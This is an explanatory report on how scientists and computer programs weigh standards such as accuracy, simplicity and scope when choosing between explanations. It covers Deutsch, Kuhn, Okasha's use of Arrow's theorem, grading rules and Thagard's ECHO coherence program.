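# Computers and the value judgements that tell good explanations from bad ones

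## Axiology and what makes one explanation better than another

Axiology is the branch of philosophy that studies what is valuable and why. It applies to explanations because people compare accounts of the same fact using standards such as accuracy, simplicity and scope, and some sense of how much each standard should count. What these comparisons involve determines whether a computer can make them and how much of the work its designers do in advance.

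### Two explanations of the seasons

In an ancient Greek myth, Hades, the god of the underworld, kidnaps Persephone, the goddess of spring, and releases her only under a marriage contract that compels her, by magic, to return to him each year. Whenever she returns, her mother Demeter, the goddess of the earth, grieves, and the land turns cold and barren. Taken as an explanation of winter, the myth competes with astronomy. People also read it as an allegory of death and renewal, as UNC Charlotte (2022) notes in a presentation to first-year students, and on that reading it does not compete with astronomy.

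In the modern account, the Earth spins on a tilted axis. Timmes, in *Reason For The Season*, puts the angle between the equator and the plane of the Earth's orbit at 23.5 degrees. Each hemisphere therefore tilts towards the Sun for half the year and away from it for the other half.

Both accounts fit what a farmer in ancient Greece would have seen, a cold season and a warm one in the same order every year. In *A new way to explain explanation*, a 2009 talk, the physicist David Deutsch asked what makes the second account better. He rejected the familiar answer that only the second can be tested, because the first can be tested too. If Demeter's grief causes winter, winter must come everywhere on Earth at once, and a single report from Australia, which is warmest when Greece is coldest, would refute the story.

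His own answer starts from how easily a storyteller could change the myth. Suppose that Hades never released Persephone, but she escaped and returns every spring for revenge. She cools his domain with spring air and drives its heat up to the surface, where it makes summer. The new story accounts for the same seasons and is just as testable, yet much of what it asserts about the world is the opposite of the original. A storyteller can freely make this change because only the myth itself connects the contract and the kidnapping to the seasons. Countless other variants would work equally well, and nobody has a reason to choose one over another.

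The tilt explanation of the seasons cannot be adjusted so easily. It relies on two facts that people can check independently of the seasons, namely that a surface leaning away from a source of heat warms up less and that the axis of a spinning sphere in space keeps pointing in the same direction. Without either fact, the explanation fails. Deutsch calls an explanation *hard to vary* when nobody can change its details without losing its ability to explain. This matters most when new evidence contradicts an explanation. On learning that Australia has summer during the Greek winter, the Greeks could have decided that Demeter banishes heat to the other hemisphere. If both hemispheres had turned out to have winter at the same time, defenders of the tilt could not have made a similar change.

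An explanation can be hard to vary and still be false. Timmes remarks that people often wrongly attribute the seasons to the Earth's changing distance from the Sun. The orbit is so nearly circular that the distance hardly changes. This idea also fails in Australia, where the seasons are reversed, because a nearer Sun would warm both hemispheres together, and no small change can save it. By Deutsch's standard it is still a far better explanation than the myth. The forum post *Explanations as Hard to Vary Assertions* gives an example of the reverse, in which someone explains a magic trick with "the conjurer did something", which is true but explains nothing.

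The problem extends beyond myths to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the causal workings inside neural networks. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi (2025) describe two research groups that analysed how a network carries out the same task. Each group produced an explanation that appeared valid, but the two mechanisms contradict each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that without agreed standards, researchers can only suspend judgement or fall back on taste.

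### What axiology asks

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* describes axiology as mainly concerned with classifying which things are good, and how good they are. One of its oldest distinctions is between what is good for its own sake and what is good for the sake of something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) introduces this distinction by asking why it is good to help people in need. Helping them is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good because it pleases them. If we keep asking why, we eventually reach something about which we can only say that it just is good, and this has *intrinsic* value. Most of the earlier answers name things with *instrumental* value, which are good as means. The philosopher G. E. Moore proposed telling the two apart by imagining a thing existing entirely alone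 and asking whether its existence would still be good.

The philosopher William Frankena's long list of intrinsic goods includes truth, knowledge and understanding. Someone who agrees with him can value knowing why winter comes without needing a further reason. The simplicity of an explanation is harder to classify. A physicist may value it only because simple theories have tended to turn out right, which makes its value instrumental, or may enjoy it for itself, as one enjoys a neat proof.

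In *Values in Science*, Ernan McMullin (1983) doubted that a single notion of value could serve every context. He worked instead with properties that are desirable in a particular kind of thing, such as speed in an antelope or sharpness in a knife. For scientific theories, he called these properties *epistemic* values, meaning those that people have reason to believe will, if pursued, help them towards secure knowledge of the world. Moral, political and practical values are good or bad on other grounds. Belief in Demeter may console a village and give it a festival, but these benefits have no bearing on whether her grief cools the ground.

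That boundary has been disputed. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid moral judgements, because how much evidence they should demand depends on how bad a mistake would be. A claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison, for example, needs more support than a claim that would do no harm if it were wrong. McMullin replied that Rudner had confused two kinds of acceptance. Deciding whether to give the drug involves lives, so moral values rightly enter. Whether the drug would poison this patient is a narrower question, and the stakes do not change the answer. This reply separates the two kinds of value in principle, but a laboratory that has to decide when to stop testing will find them harder to separate, and McMullin conceded that the line between epistemic and merely pragmatic decisions can be hard to draw.

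The term *axiology of science* refers both to the aims and standards by which scientists judge theories and to the study of them. It is the part of axiology most directly relevant to the computers in this report.

### The usual standards

When scientists accept a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals, they make an *inference to the best explanation*, which philosophers also call abduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts it with deduction, in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion. For example, opposite seasons in the two hemispheres and a Sun that climbs higher in summer very strongly support the hypothesis that Earth's axis is tilted, but they don't entail it. *Abductive Reasoning in Science* notes that philosophers disagree about what inference to the best explanation commits a reasoner to. A review of Igor Douven's book *The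 Art of Abduction* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews mentions one version in which a reasoner infers that the best explanation is true, and another in which the reasoner only raises a theory's probability as its explanatory merits grow.

Either version needs a measure of "best", which *explanatory standards* provide. These are the properties that count in favour of an explanation, and many authors call them explanatory virtues. Ingrid Zukerman's *A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues* (2024) collects definitions from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and six standards recur often enough to define here.

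*Accuracy* is how well an explanation fits the evidence. An account of the seasons that dates the coldest weeks correctly is more accurate than one that is a month off.

*Consistency* is both internal and external. The parts of an explanation must not contradict each other, as they would in a myth that put Persephone above and below ground at the same moment. The explanation should also agree with other things that people have good reason to believe. McMullin's example is steady-state cosmology, a late-1940s rival to the Big Bang theory. Critics immediately objected that it broke the law of conservation of energy.

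An explanation has *scope* when it accounts for more than the observations it first had to cover. For example, the tilt of the Earth's axis explains why some months are warm and others cold, but it also explains why the Sun's height in the sky changes over the year.

*Simplicity* means explaining the same facts with fewer theoretical requirements: one leaning axis, say, in place of three gods, a contract and a spell.

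*Fruitfulness* is a theory's record of leading to further discoveries. A Greek astronomer who knew only the Greek climate, but had realised that the Earth's tilt causes the seasons, could have predicted that travellers who sailed far enough south would find summer in December.

*Unification* means explaining more kinds of facts with the same amount of theory. McMullin pointed to plate tectonics, which within about twenty years brought previously unrelated parts of geology under one account. Most geologists accepted it even though they had no mechanism for how the plates moved.

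The literature is less settled than this list suggests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat scope and unification as one standard, while Zukerman defines them separately, and she found authors using the word "precision" for different things. It is also debatable where "hard to vary" belongs. A commenter on *Explanations as Hard to Vary Assertions* called it a simplicity standard under another name, since an explanation that nobody can vary has no redundant parts. The comment has some merit, because someone who preferred simplicity would cut the idle details from the Persephone story. But the same commenter raised a harder problem, which is that neither version shows why simplicity should be a sign of truth.

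### Standards in use and signs of truth

People may value a property in explanations even if it doesn't reliably indicate truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the properties that scientists value in practice *explanatory values*, and those that reliably indicate truth *explanatory virtues*. They argue that a research community improves by bringing its explanatory values into line with the explanatory virtues. Douven's defence of abduction similarly addresses both how commonly people reason this way and whether it is rational to do so. Evidence that people commonly use abduction does not establish that it is rational.

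Philosophers disagree about which standards for explanations bear on truth. According to Zukerman, Bas van Fraassen counted consistency and fit with the data as epistemic virtues, and simplicity, unification and explanatory power as pragmatic ones, which give people reasons to prefer a theory whether or not it is true. If he is right, many of the usual standards describe what makes a theory convenient.

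McMullin defended the longer list first on historical grounds. Medieval astronomers had two incompatible systems. Ptolemy's predicted the positions of the planets well, while Aristotle's offered a physical explanation. Thomas Aquinas concluded that there must be two sorts of astronomy, but in the seventeenth century it became clear that one science could both predict and explain. McMullin stressed that this outcome was not necessary. Scientists learned from experience that insisting on coherence and fruitfulness tends to improve accuracy in the long run. He also argued that a philosopher can construct a theory of scientific knowledge that shows why demands such as fruitfulness are reasonable.

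He offered both as outlines, and the historical one seems stronger. But it supports the standards only over centuries and across whole sciences. It doesn't establish how to weigh simplicity against accuracy when comparing two particular theories at a given time, and a machine needs such a weighting to rank them.

### Objectives and proxies

Engineers usually direct a system with an *objective*, a quantity they build or train it to increase or reduce, such as the error in its predictions. "Good explanation" is not a quantity, so they need a *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for what they want. Zukerman mentions that experimenters who study how people perceive explanations work with measurable attributes such as word count. If word count were the proxy for simplicity, "Demeter is sad" would score better than any explanation of the seasons by the Earth's tilt.

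A more careful proxy shows the same gap. Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn "hard to vary" into a formula for the score of an explanation *E*:

hv(*E*) = log Acc(*E*) − *k*(*E*)

Acc(*E*) is the probability that the explanation assigns to the data it was fitted to, and *k*(*E*) is a measure of its complexity, such as the length of the shortest computer program that can generate it. An explanation counts as hard to vary if it is at a local peak of this score, meaning that no small edit raises it. The Persephone myth fails this test, as it should, because removing the marriage contract but keeping Demeter's yearly grief lowers the complexity without changing the predictions, which raises the score.

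A bare summary such as "Greece is cold when Australia is warm, and the reverse half a year later" is short and fits the data, and most small edits make it either longer or wrong. On data about warm and cold months alone, it could outscore the tilt explanation, which takes more words to state, even though the summary names no cause. Deutsch regards such explanationless theories as a worse obstacle to progress than untestable ones, and compares them to being told that a wizard did it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi guard against this by requiring any valid explanation in their field to trace a step-by-step causal chain, but that requirement is not a term in the formula, so somebody has to check it before the scoring starts.

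### Four abilities

Judging explanations therefore takes more than one ability, and a machine might have some without the rest. This report uses its own working division into four abilities, the first two based on a distinction in McMullin's essay. He separated *evaluating*, judging how far a particular thing has some property, from *valuing*, judging how much that property should matter in things of its kind. A vet can measure an antelope's speed without having a view on whether speed matters more than strength.

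*Applying* a standard corresponds to McMullin's evaluating. A program could receive an explanation as a list of details, with a few substitutes for each. It would swap the details one at a time, recalculate the predictions and count the swaps that spoil them. Replacing the contract in the myth with revenge would leave the predictions unchanged. Setting the Earth's tilt to zero would remove the seasons, and letting the axis swing round so that the north always leans towards the Sun would give the north permanent summer. The program would correctly rank the tilt above the myth, but people would have chosen the standard, broken the explanations into details and worked out how predictions follow from them.

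*Weighing* means trading standards off against each other. A century of temperature records from one town will predict next January there better than the tilt of the Earth's axis alone can, but the tilt covers the whole planet. To choose between the two as accounts of climate, the program needs a measure of how much local accuracy a given gain in scope is worth. Its designer can type in a number, but then the designer has settled the trade-off and the program only does the arithmetic. Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, argued that no rule could settle it for everyone. McMullin observed that scientists learn how to weigh standards by watching other scientists judge, not from a method book. A machine might therefore learn weights from examples too.

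*Revising* a standard means changing it for reasons. In some tellings of the myth, Persephone eats seeds in the underworld and owes Hades a month for each. Changing six seeds to three halves the predicted winter, so the program counts the seeds as a detail that matters to the explanation. A person sees at once that the storyteller picked the number to match the winter, and that nothing outside the story connects seeds with months. The remedy is a stricter standard, on which a detail counts only if people can check its role independently of the seasons. The program cannot arrive at that standard because it can judge the seeds only by its existing count, which they pass. The philosopher Larry Laudan held that scientists revise even their aims for reasons.

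*Holding* a standard means being committed to it as one's own. If an operator changed one line of the program to reward explanations that include more gods, the program would rank the myth first from then on, and nothing in it would count the change as a loss. An astronomer given the same instruction might comply in public but still believe in the tilt, or might refuse or resign. Whether a machine could ever hold a standard in this sense is disputed, and Deutsch has his own argument about it.

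## Kuhn's claim that no rule settles which theory is better

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn claimed that proof cannot settle the choice between an established theory and a radical rival. Critics accused him of making theory choice "a matter of mob psychology". He answered them in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, a lecture he gave in 1973 and published in 1977, where he argued that no rule settles how to weigh the standards for judging theories.

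Kuhn agreed that the usual standards for judging theories give scientists a shared basis for choosing between them, and he named five: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. But two scientists who accept all five can still choose different theories. Each standard is imprecise, so they may apply it differently, and when standards conflict, they may disagree about which matters more.

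### Copernicus and Ptolemy

Kuhn's main example is the choice between two systems of astronomy. Ptolemy's put a motionless Earth at the centre. Copernicus, in a book published in 1543, put the Sun there and made the Earth one of the planets.

Kuhn said that Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's in predicting the planets' positions until Johannes Kepler drastically revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, by the philosopher John Norton (2012), gives Copernicus a slight edge because he had more recent observations, but adds that a follower of Ptolemy could have caught up with some effort. Kepler must therefore have had reasons other than accuracy for working on the Sun-centred system. Without such reasons, Kuhn said, nobody would have made the improvements.

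Ptolemy's theory was clearly more consistent with the physics of the time, which needed a central, motionless Earth to explain why stones fall, how water pumps work and why clouds cross the sky slowly.

Which system is simpler depends on what one counts. Calculating a planet's position on a given night took about as much labour in Copernicus's system as in Ptolemy's. But planets sometimes seem to stop and travel backwards among the stars, and to explain this in outline Copernicus needed one circle per planet where Ptolemy needed two. Kepler and Galileo cared about the number of circles. For most professional astronomers, who spent their days calculating positions, labour was the more natural thing to count.

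The philosopher Samir Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, observes that this kind of imprecision can be fixed. An astronomer can split simplicity into two standards, "few circles" and "easy sums", each of which is clear enough. But splitting adds one more standard to weigh, so the harder problem is deciding how much weight each standard should get.

Two theories can also be accurate about different facts. In eighteenth-century chemistry, the oxygen theory of burning accounted for the weights of substances before and after a reaction, which the older phlogiston theory had scarcely tried to do. But only the phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do. A chemist who wanted the more accurate theory first had to decide which facts were more important to get right.

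### What weights do

Suppose that theory A scores 9 out of 10 for accuracy and 3 for simplicity, while theory B scores 5 and 8. One scientist gives accuracy a weight of 0.7 and simplicity a weight of 0.3:

A: 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 3 = 7.2

B: 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.9

A colleague reverses the weights and gets 4.8 for A and 7.1 for B. The two agree on every score but disagree about which theory is better. A scores higher whenever accuracy has more than five-ninths (about 0.56) of the total weight, and B scores higher whenever it has less.

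Kuhn held that neither scientist need be irrational or unscientific. His complaint was that there are too many algorithms for choosing between theories. Each set of weights yields one, many of them are equally defensible, and nothing picks out the right one. Okasha thinks the common summary of Kuhn's view, "there is no algorithm for theory choice", is easy to misread. Kuhn did not think every algorithm was acceptable. If A beats B on all five standards, an algorithm that chooses B is plainly a bad one.

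### Are these value judgements?

Kuhn said that the standards work as values that influence a choice, rather than as rules that determine it. Rudner's argument, twenty years earlier, was about moral values. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough, and Rudner held that this depends on how serious a mistake would be.

Suppose that passing a poisonous batch of a drug would do 99 times as much harm as throwing away a safe one. Passing the batch then has the lower expected harm only if the probability that it is safe exceeds 99 per cent. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the probability would only have to exceed 50 per cent, even though the laboratory evidence could be identical. Rudner also wondered how sure the scientists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, needed to be that their test would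 not start a chain reaction and destroy the planet.

Norton replies to Rudner much as McMullin does. Norton argues that a scientist who reports how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis makes no moral judgement. The moral question arises when the same person, as a member of society, recommends a procedure or advises a government. Norton adds that such cases are rare. When Niels Bohr accepted the hypotheses behind his 1913 model of the atom, he could not have decided how much evidence to require by considering their eventual role in nuclear weapons.

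The distinction also applies to software. A program that reports a probability of 97 per cent leaves Rudner's decision, whether to accept the hypothesis, to its user. If it prints "accepted" instead, it applies a threshold set by someone who judged how bad a mistake would be.

McMullin had other grounds for believing that values belong in science. He argued that judging a theory is closer in structure to a value judgement than to following a rule. The logical positivists, who dominated the philosophy of science in the early twentieth century, accepted what McMullin called evaluating, at least for clearly defined properties, but excluded valuing as subjective. McMullin replied that scientists have to do both. Even drawing a curve through a set of measurements takes skilled decisions about how far to extend it and which factors are relevant. Nineteenth-century writers could overlook these decisions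 because they expected every law to approach an exact description, which would leave less and less room for judgement.

Norton thinks "value" is the wrong word, for two reasons. First, people pursue values for their own sake, whereas scientists look for simple theories in the hope of getting closer to the truth. Second, people can choose their values, which is why a pacifist and a militarist can disagree about killing without either having a fact wrong. But nobody can choose which standards lead to true theories. A community that judged theories by reading entrails would end up with bad theories no matter how firmly its members agreed. Norton therefore prefers the neutral word "criteria". He thinks simplicity has no general power to indicate truth, and that where it does help, it stands in for particular background facts about the subject.

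The complaint appears more bluntly in a 2011 course note from the University of Pittsburgh, where Norton teaches. The note's example is an imaginary crazy cult with an elaborate doctrine, whose members share a stable set of values, find them vague, argue about how to apply them and give reasons. Everything Kuhn wrote about scientists would also be true of the cult's members, so he cannot have identified what makes science succeed.

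This dispute is partly about the word "values". McMullin defines epistemic values as ones that people have reason to think will lead them towards knowledge, so they are means to an end. Kuhn also wrote, in a passage that Norton quotes, that scientists learn their values partly from experience. Norton is still right that Kuhn never explained why his five standards should lead to the truth. Kuhn's excuse was that he had not solved the problem of induction, which is how to justify conclusions that go beyond what people have observed. But people can see that an inconsistent theory must be partly false without solving that problem.

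Norton's objection also implies that if simplicity should count according to how well it has guided scientists in a field, its weight can be right or wrong for that field. The two scientists with opposite weights might then eventually learn which of them had chosen better. That would not have helped an astronomer in 1600, who had to choose before the results were known.

### Arrow's theorem

Kuhn assumed that acceptable ways of combining the standards exist. Okasha asked whether there are any, using a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow considered rules that take each voter's ranking of some options and produce a single ranking for society. Okasha replaced the voters with standards and the options with theories. Each standard gives a ranking, such as the order of the theories from most to least accurate, and the rule has to combine these rankings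 into an overall order from best to worst.

Arrow proposed four conditions, which in Okasha's version are as follows.

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule must produce an overall ranking whatever rankings it receives.
- *Weak Pareto*: a theory that beats another on every standard must rank above it overall.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the overall order of two theories must depend only on how each standard ranks those two, and not on where some other theory stands.
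- *Non-dictatorship*: there must be no standard on which a lead always guarantees a lead overall.

Each looks hard to refuse. Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no rule can satisfy all four.

Majority rule shows how the trouble starts. Suppose that three standards rank three theories like this:

| Standard | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Simplicity | B | C | A |
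| Scope | C | A | B |

Suppose we compare theories A, B and C on accuracy, scope and simplicity, and prefer whichever of two theories wins on more standards. A beats B on accuracy and scope, and B beats C on accuracy and simplicity. We would then expect A to beat C, but C beats A on scope and simplicity. Each theory loses to one of the others, so none is best by this rule.

Other rules avoid the circle but break one of the conditions. A programmer might award two points for each first place and one for each second. Suppose that three of Kuhn's five standards rank A first, B second and C third, while the other two rank B first, C second and A third. B wins by 7 points to 6. Now suppose that C does worse than A on those last two standards. A gains two points and wins by 8 to 7. This violates independence, because A and B still compare with each other exactly as before on every standard. Arrow's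 proof covers every rule that anyone could write.

The theorem requires at least three theories because two cannot be ranked in a circle. With only two, no third theory can affect how they are ranked, so independence holds automatically and majority rule satisfies all four conditions. Kuhn's examples are mostly pairs, such as oxygen against phlogiston, but Okasha doubts that this makes the problem much less serious. Climate scientists compare many models at once. A researcher who finds that two quantities rise and fall together has at least three explanations to consider, since either could cause the other or something else could cause both.

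If Okasha's argument holds, scientists are in a worse position than Kuhn believed. When there are too many good rules, scientists can look for further requirements to narrow the list, or accept that rational people may use different rules. Neither helps if no rule meets even the minimal requirements.

Some empiricists would be tempted to give up non-dictatorship and let accuracy decide everything, using simplicity only to break ties. Okasha objects that real data contain errors. A theory with enough adjustable parts can fit the errors as well as the facts, which statisticians call overfitting, and always preferring the closer fit would favour such a theory.

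### Escaping with richer information

Okasha prefers a different solution, from the economist Amartya Sen. Arrow's rules use only rankings, which contain very little information. A ranking shows that A is simpler than B but not by how much, and it gives no way to compare an advantage in simplicity with an advantage in accuracy. Sen showed that acceptable rules exist once they can use scores that are comparable across voters.

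Suppose theories A and B keep their earlier scores, and a new theory C scores 1 for accuracy and 4 for simplicity. For scope, A scores 6, B scores 4 and C scores 7. These scores produce the rankings in the table, including the circle. But with equal weights the totals are 18 for A, 17 for B and 12 for C, so the circle disappears. Majority rule could not take into account that C beat A by only one point each on simplicity and scope but lost by 8 on accuracy.

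A weighted sum of scores means something only when somebody has settled how many points of simplicity are worth one point of accuracy. With weights of 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for simplicity, A beat B by 7.2 to 5.9 when simplicity was marked out of 10. If someone marks simplicity out of 100 instead, so that A has 30 and B has 80, B wins by 27.5 to 15.3, even though the theories have not changed.

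Multiplying scores requires less comparability between standards than adding them does. If every standard has a true zero and no negative scores, percentage gains are comparable even when each standard keeps its own scale. It then makes sense to say that one theory has 10 per cent less scope than another but is 15 per cent more accurate. Multiplying accuracy by simplicity gives 27 for A and 40 for B. Marking simplicity out of 100 instead of 10 changes these to 270 and 400, so B still scores higher.

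Some statistical methods already work with comparable scores. The Akaike criterion, which statisticians use to choose between curves, scores a hypothesis as

log-likelihood − *k*

where the likelihood is roughly the probability of the observed data if the hypothesis were true, and *k* is the number of adjustable parameters. A straight line, *y* = *a* + *bx*, has two parameters, and a parabola, *y* = *a* + *bx* + *cx*², has three. The parabola therefore wins only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's formula for "hard to vary" has the same shape. Bayesian methods, which multiply a hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood, also escape the theorem.

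Making the scores comparable brings back Kuhn's problem, because many rules then satisfy the four conditions, and the conditions do not determine which one to use. Supporters of the Akaike and Bayesian rules each argue that theirs is correct, and Okasha left open whether those arguments succeed.

In *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, a reply to Okasha's article of the same main title, Jacob Stegenga (2015) doubts that scientists can often take this route. Counting parameters measures the simplicity of curves, but of little else. In the 1940s biologists debated whether genes consist of protein or of DNA, and neither theory had any parameters to count. Okasha himself thinks that scientists can at best rank theories by their fruitfulness. The Akaike and Bayesian rules also have no separate term for scope or fruitfulness. A Bayesian might say that these two criteria help to set the prior probabilities,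 but converting them into probabilities would require another rule, and Stegenga argues that the theorem would apply to that rule too.

He also raises a problem about measurement. Statisticians usually measure a theory's fit by squaring its errors and adding them up, but they could just as well use fourth powers, and the choice can change which theory fits better. Suppose one theory misses three observations by 3, 0 and 0, and its rival misses each by 2. The squared errors add up to 9 for the first theory and 12 for the rival, so the first fits better. With fourth powers, the totals are 81 and 48, so the rival fits better.

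Theory choice also has no agreed list of standards to correspond to an election's list of voters. Carl Hempel, Bas van Fraassen and Helen Longino each drew up a different set, and Longino's includes applicability to human needs. Splitting vague standards into precise ones makes the list even longer. Stegenga concedes that this may not affect the theorem, which would hold for any reasonable list, but it does affect anyone who has to write the list into a program.

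Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, replied that Stegenga had asked for too much, because standards don't need to share a scale. Separate scales with true zeros are enough, as in the multiplication example. He also thought it an exaggeration to call squared errors a mere convention, because the measure has many useful properties. But he accepted that comparable scores are often unavailable, so the two largely agree on the main point.

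### Does the theorem apply at all?

Michael Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, objected to unrestricted domain, the requirement that a rule handle every possible combination of rankings. How well a theory fits the data depends on the data, which could have been different, but its simplicity does not depend on them. If Copernicus's theory uses fewer circles than Ptolemy's, no observation could have made it use more. Some rankings could therefore never occur, and there is no point in requiring a rule to handle them.

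Morreau built a small model of science with seven theories and two standards, fit and simplicity. Seven theories can be ranked in 47,293 ways if ties are allowed, so two standards give more than 2.2 billion combinations of rankings. In the model, at most 511 of these could arise, one for each possible body of data. He concluded that Arrow's theorem does not apply there, and probably does not apply in real science either.

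Okasha accepted the criticism but not the conclusion, because mathematicians have shown that Arrow's result still holds on many restricted domains, and nobody had proved that it fails on this one. The economist John Weymark gave a partial answer by showing that a rule can meet the remaining conditions when there are two standards, one of them fixed like simplicity, and neither produces ties. But under such a rule, a single standard always decides at least one pair among any three theories. For example, a rule could meet these conditions by putting the simplest theory first, however badly it predicts, and ranking the others by accuracy, but no scientist would want to use it.

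Morreau also proved a related result that matters more for programmers. People write a program once and run it on many sets of theories, so they may want it to treat every set alike. If C compares with D on each standard exactly as A compares with B, the program should order both pairs the same way. But if the theories vary enough that every possible pattern of rankings among three of them occurs somewhere, no rule that works from rankings can combine this equal treatment with weak Pareto and non-dictatorship. Morreau did not claim that theories in real science vary this much. He also saw nothing unscientific in weighing fit against simplicity differently in ecology and in physics, and a programmer who agrees could write different rules for different fields.

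### Grades instead of rankings

In the working paper *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, Thomas Boyer-Kassem (2026) proposes that scientists grade each theory on each standard with words such as "very good", "good" and "fair". These grades give more information than a ranking and less than a score. They have an order, but adding or averaging them makes no sense. A programmer could assign 10 points to "excellent" and 7 to "very good", but those numbers would have no justification, and one mistaken grade would always shift the total.

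Boyer-Kassem adapts results that Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proved about elections. Infinitely many rules for turning grades into rankings satisfy his versions of Arrow's conditions and several other conditions. To guard against error, he then adds another requirement. If theory A ranks at least as high as theory B overall, exaggerating the grades on a standard where B has the higher grade should not raise B's overall result or lower A's. No rule meets this requirement for all pairs of theories. Exactly one rule, which Balinski and Laraki call Majority Judgment, meets it for sharply opposed pairs, meaning that the better one theory does on a standard, the worse the other does.

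The rule lines up a theory's grades from highest to lowest and takes the middle one. If two theories tie, it looks at the grades on either side of the middle, and prefers the theory whose grades are higher or closer together. Boyer-Kassem imagines an astronomer in about 1600 who gives these grades:

| Standard | Ptolemy | Copernicus |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Good | Good |
| Consistency | Good | Bad |
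| Simplicity | Fair | Very good |

Each theory's middle grade is "good", so the remaining grades break the tie. These are "good" and "fair" for Ptolemy, and "very good" and "bad" for Copernicus. Ptolemy wins because his are closer together. If the astronomer counts simplicity twice, each theory has two middle grades. They are "good" and "fair" for Ptolemy, and "very good" and "good" for Copernicus, so Copernicus wins.

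Boyer-Kassem regards this as a precise version of Kuhn's thesis, because the rule is fixed but scientists still differ over standards, grades and weights. He also replies to Morreau that even if two given theories could not have been more or less simple than they are, people want one rule that works for any theories and any standards, so the rule should accept any grades.

The proposal assumes that the grades form a common scale. "Good" for accuracy must mean the same level of merit as "good" for simplicity, a comparability that Stegenga said scientists usually lack. Boyer-Kassem points out that reviewers of papers and grant applications grade this way all the time. That is good evidence that people can assign such grades, but weaker evidence that the grades match from one standard to the next.

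Combining the grades of several scientists also requires deciding whether to start with each scientist or with each standard. Boyer-Kassem gives an example with three scientists, three equally weighted standards and two theories. One theory wins if each scientist's grades are reduced to an overall verdict before the verdicts are combined, but the other wins if the scientists' grades are first combined on each standard. He recommends starting with each scientist, since scientists may understand the standards differently.

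### What a programmer has to justify

A programmer can write any of these rules in a few lines. It is harder to justify the choice of standards, the way of measuring each, the scale that makes them comparable, and the weights. These choices are easiest to justify when the program has a narrow purpose. For example, someone who only wants a curve that will predict new measurements from the same source can test different penalties for complexity on data held back from the fitting, and keep the penalty whose curve predicts best.

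Larger choices between theories rarely offer such a test. A programmer could look for weights that pick the eventual winners of past disputes, but this would assume that the right theories won. Weights that suit planetary astronomy might also fail in chemistry, as Norton's view of simplicity suggests. If there is no good argument for particular weights, the program can still report how much its result depends on them. For theory A, with scores of 9 and 3, and theory B, with 5 and 8, it would print that A is better if accuracy counts for more than 0.56 of the total, and leave the user to decide whether it does.

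## ECHO: a program that ranks explanations by coherence

Paul Thagard's *Explanatory coherence* (1989) introduced ECHO, a computer program for choosing between rival explanations. A user enters observations and hypotheses and states which hypotheses explain which observations. ECHO builds a network from these statements and gives each hypothesis a score between −1 (complete rejection) and 1 (complete acceptance). Kuhn had argued that no rule settles how much weight each standard should get, but ECHO cannot run without weights, so Thagard had to choose them.

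### The seven principles

Thagard, a philosopher, based the program on a theory about propositions. Two propositions *cohere* if they hold together because of their part in explanations, and *incohere* if they resist holding together. Mills and Gutierrez (2016), in *Paul Thagard Explanatory Coherence*, summarise the seven principles of the original theory:

1. *Symmetry*: if P coheres with Q, then Q coheres with P, and the same goes for incoherence.
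2. *Explanation*: a hypothesis coheres with whatever it explains, and hypotheses that explain something together cohere with each other. The more hypotheses an explanation needs, the less each of them coheres with the others and with what they explain.
3. *Analogy*: if analogous hypotheses explain analogous facts, the hypotheses cohere, and so do the facts. If dissimilar hypotheses explain similar facts, the hypotheses incohere.
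4. *Data priority*: a report of an observation has some acceptability of its own.
5. *Contradiction*: propositions that contradict each other incohere.
6. *Acceptability*: how acceptable a proposition is depends on how well it coheres with the others. A hypothesis that explains only a little of the relevant evidence is weak.
7. *System coherence*: the coherence of the whole system depends on the coherence between its parts.

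The principle of explanation covers both scope and simplicity. A hypothesis gains support from every observation it explains, and loses some for every other hypothesis it needs to explain them. Accuracy has no direct place, because in this scheme a hypothesis either explains an observation or does not. Fruitfulness has no principle of its own.

Thagard later changed the list of principles. He had been stretching "contradiction" to cover hypotheses that could both be true but that scientists treat as rivals. For example, a meteorite and a fall in sea level could both have helped to kill the dinosaurs, yet scientists generally argue for one against the other. Thagard (1997), in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, therefore includes a principle of *competition* and no longer lists system coherence. Under the new principle, two hypotheses that explain the same thing incohere unless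 some explanation connects them. Thagard had to make this revision himself because ECHO has no way to revise its own principles.

### How the network works

ECHO represents each proposition as a *unit*, which has a changing score called its *activation*. A typical line of input is

(EXPLAIN '(H1 H2) 'E1)

which means that hypotheses H1 and H2 together explain the evidence E1. In response, ECHO creates three positive links: between H1 and E1, between H2 and E1, and between H1 and H2. Units with positive activation raise each other's scores through a positive link. Propositions that contradict each other or compete get a negative link, through which a unit with positive activation lowers the other's score.

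Simplicity affects the weights of the positive links. If one hypothesis is enough to explain an observation, the link between them has full weight. If two hypotheses are needed, each link has half the weight, and if three are needed, each has a third.

Observations get their advantage from a special evidence unit, whose activation stays at 1. It has a positive link to every proposition that the user has labelled as data. All other units normally start at 0, so activation spreads from the evidence unit to the observations, then to the hypotheses that explain them, and then to any deeper hypotheses that explain those. Despite this advantage, ECHO can reject an observation that coheres only with unacceptable propositions.

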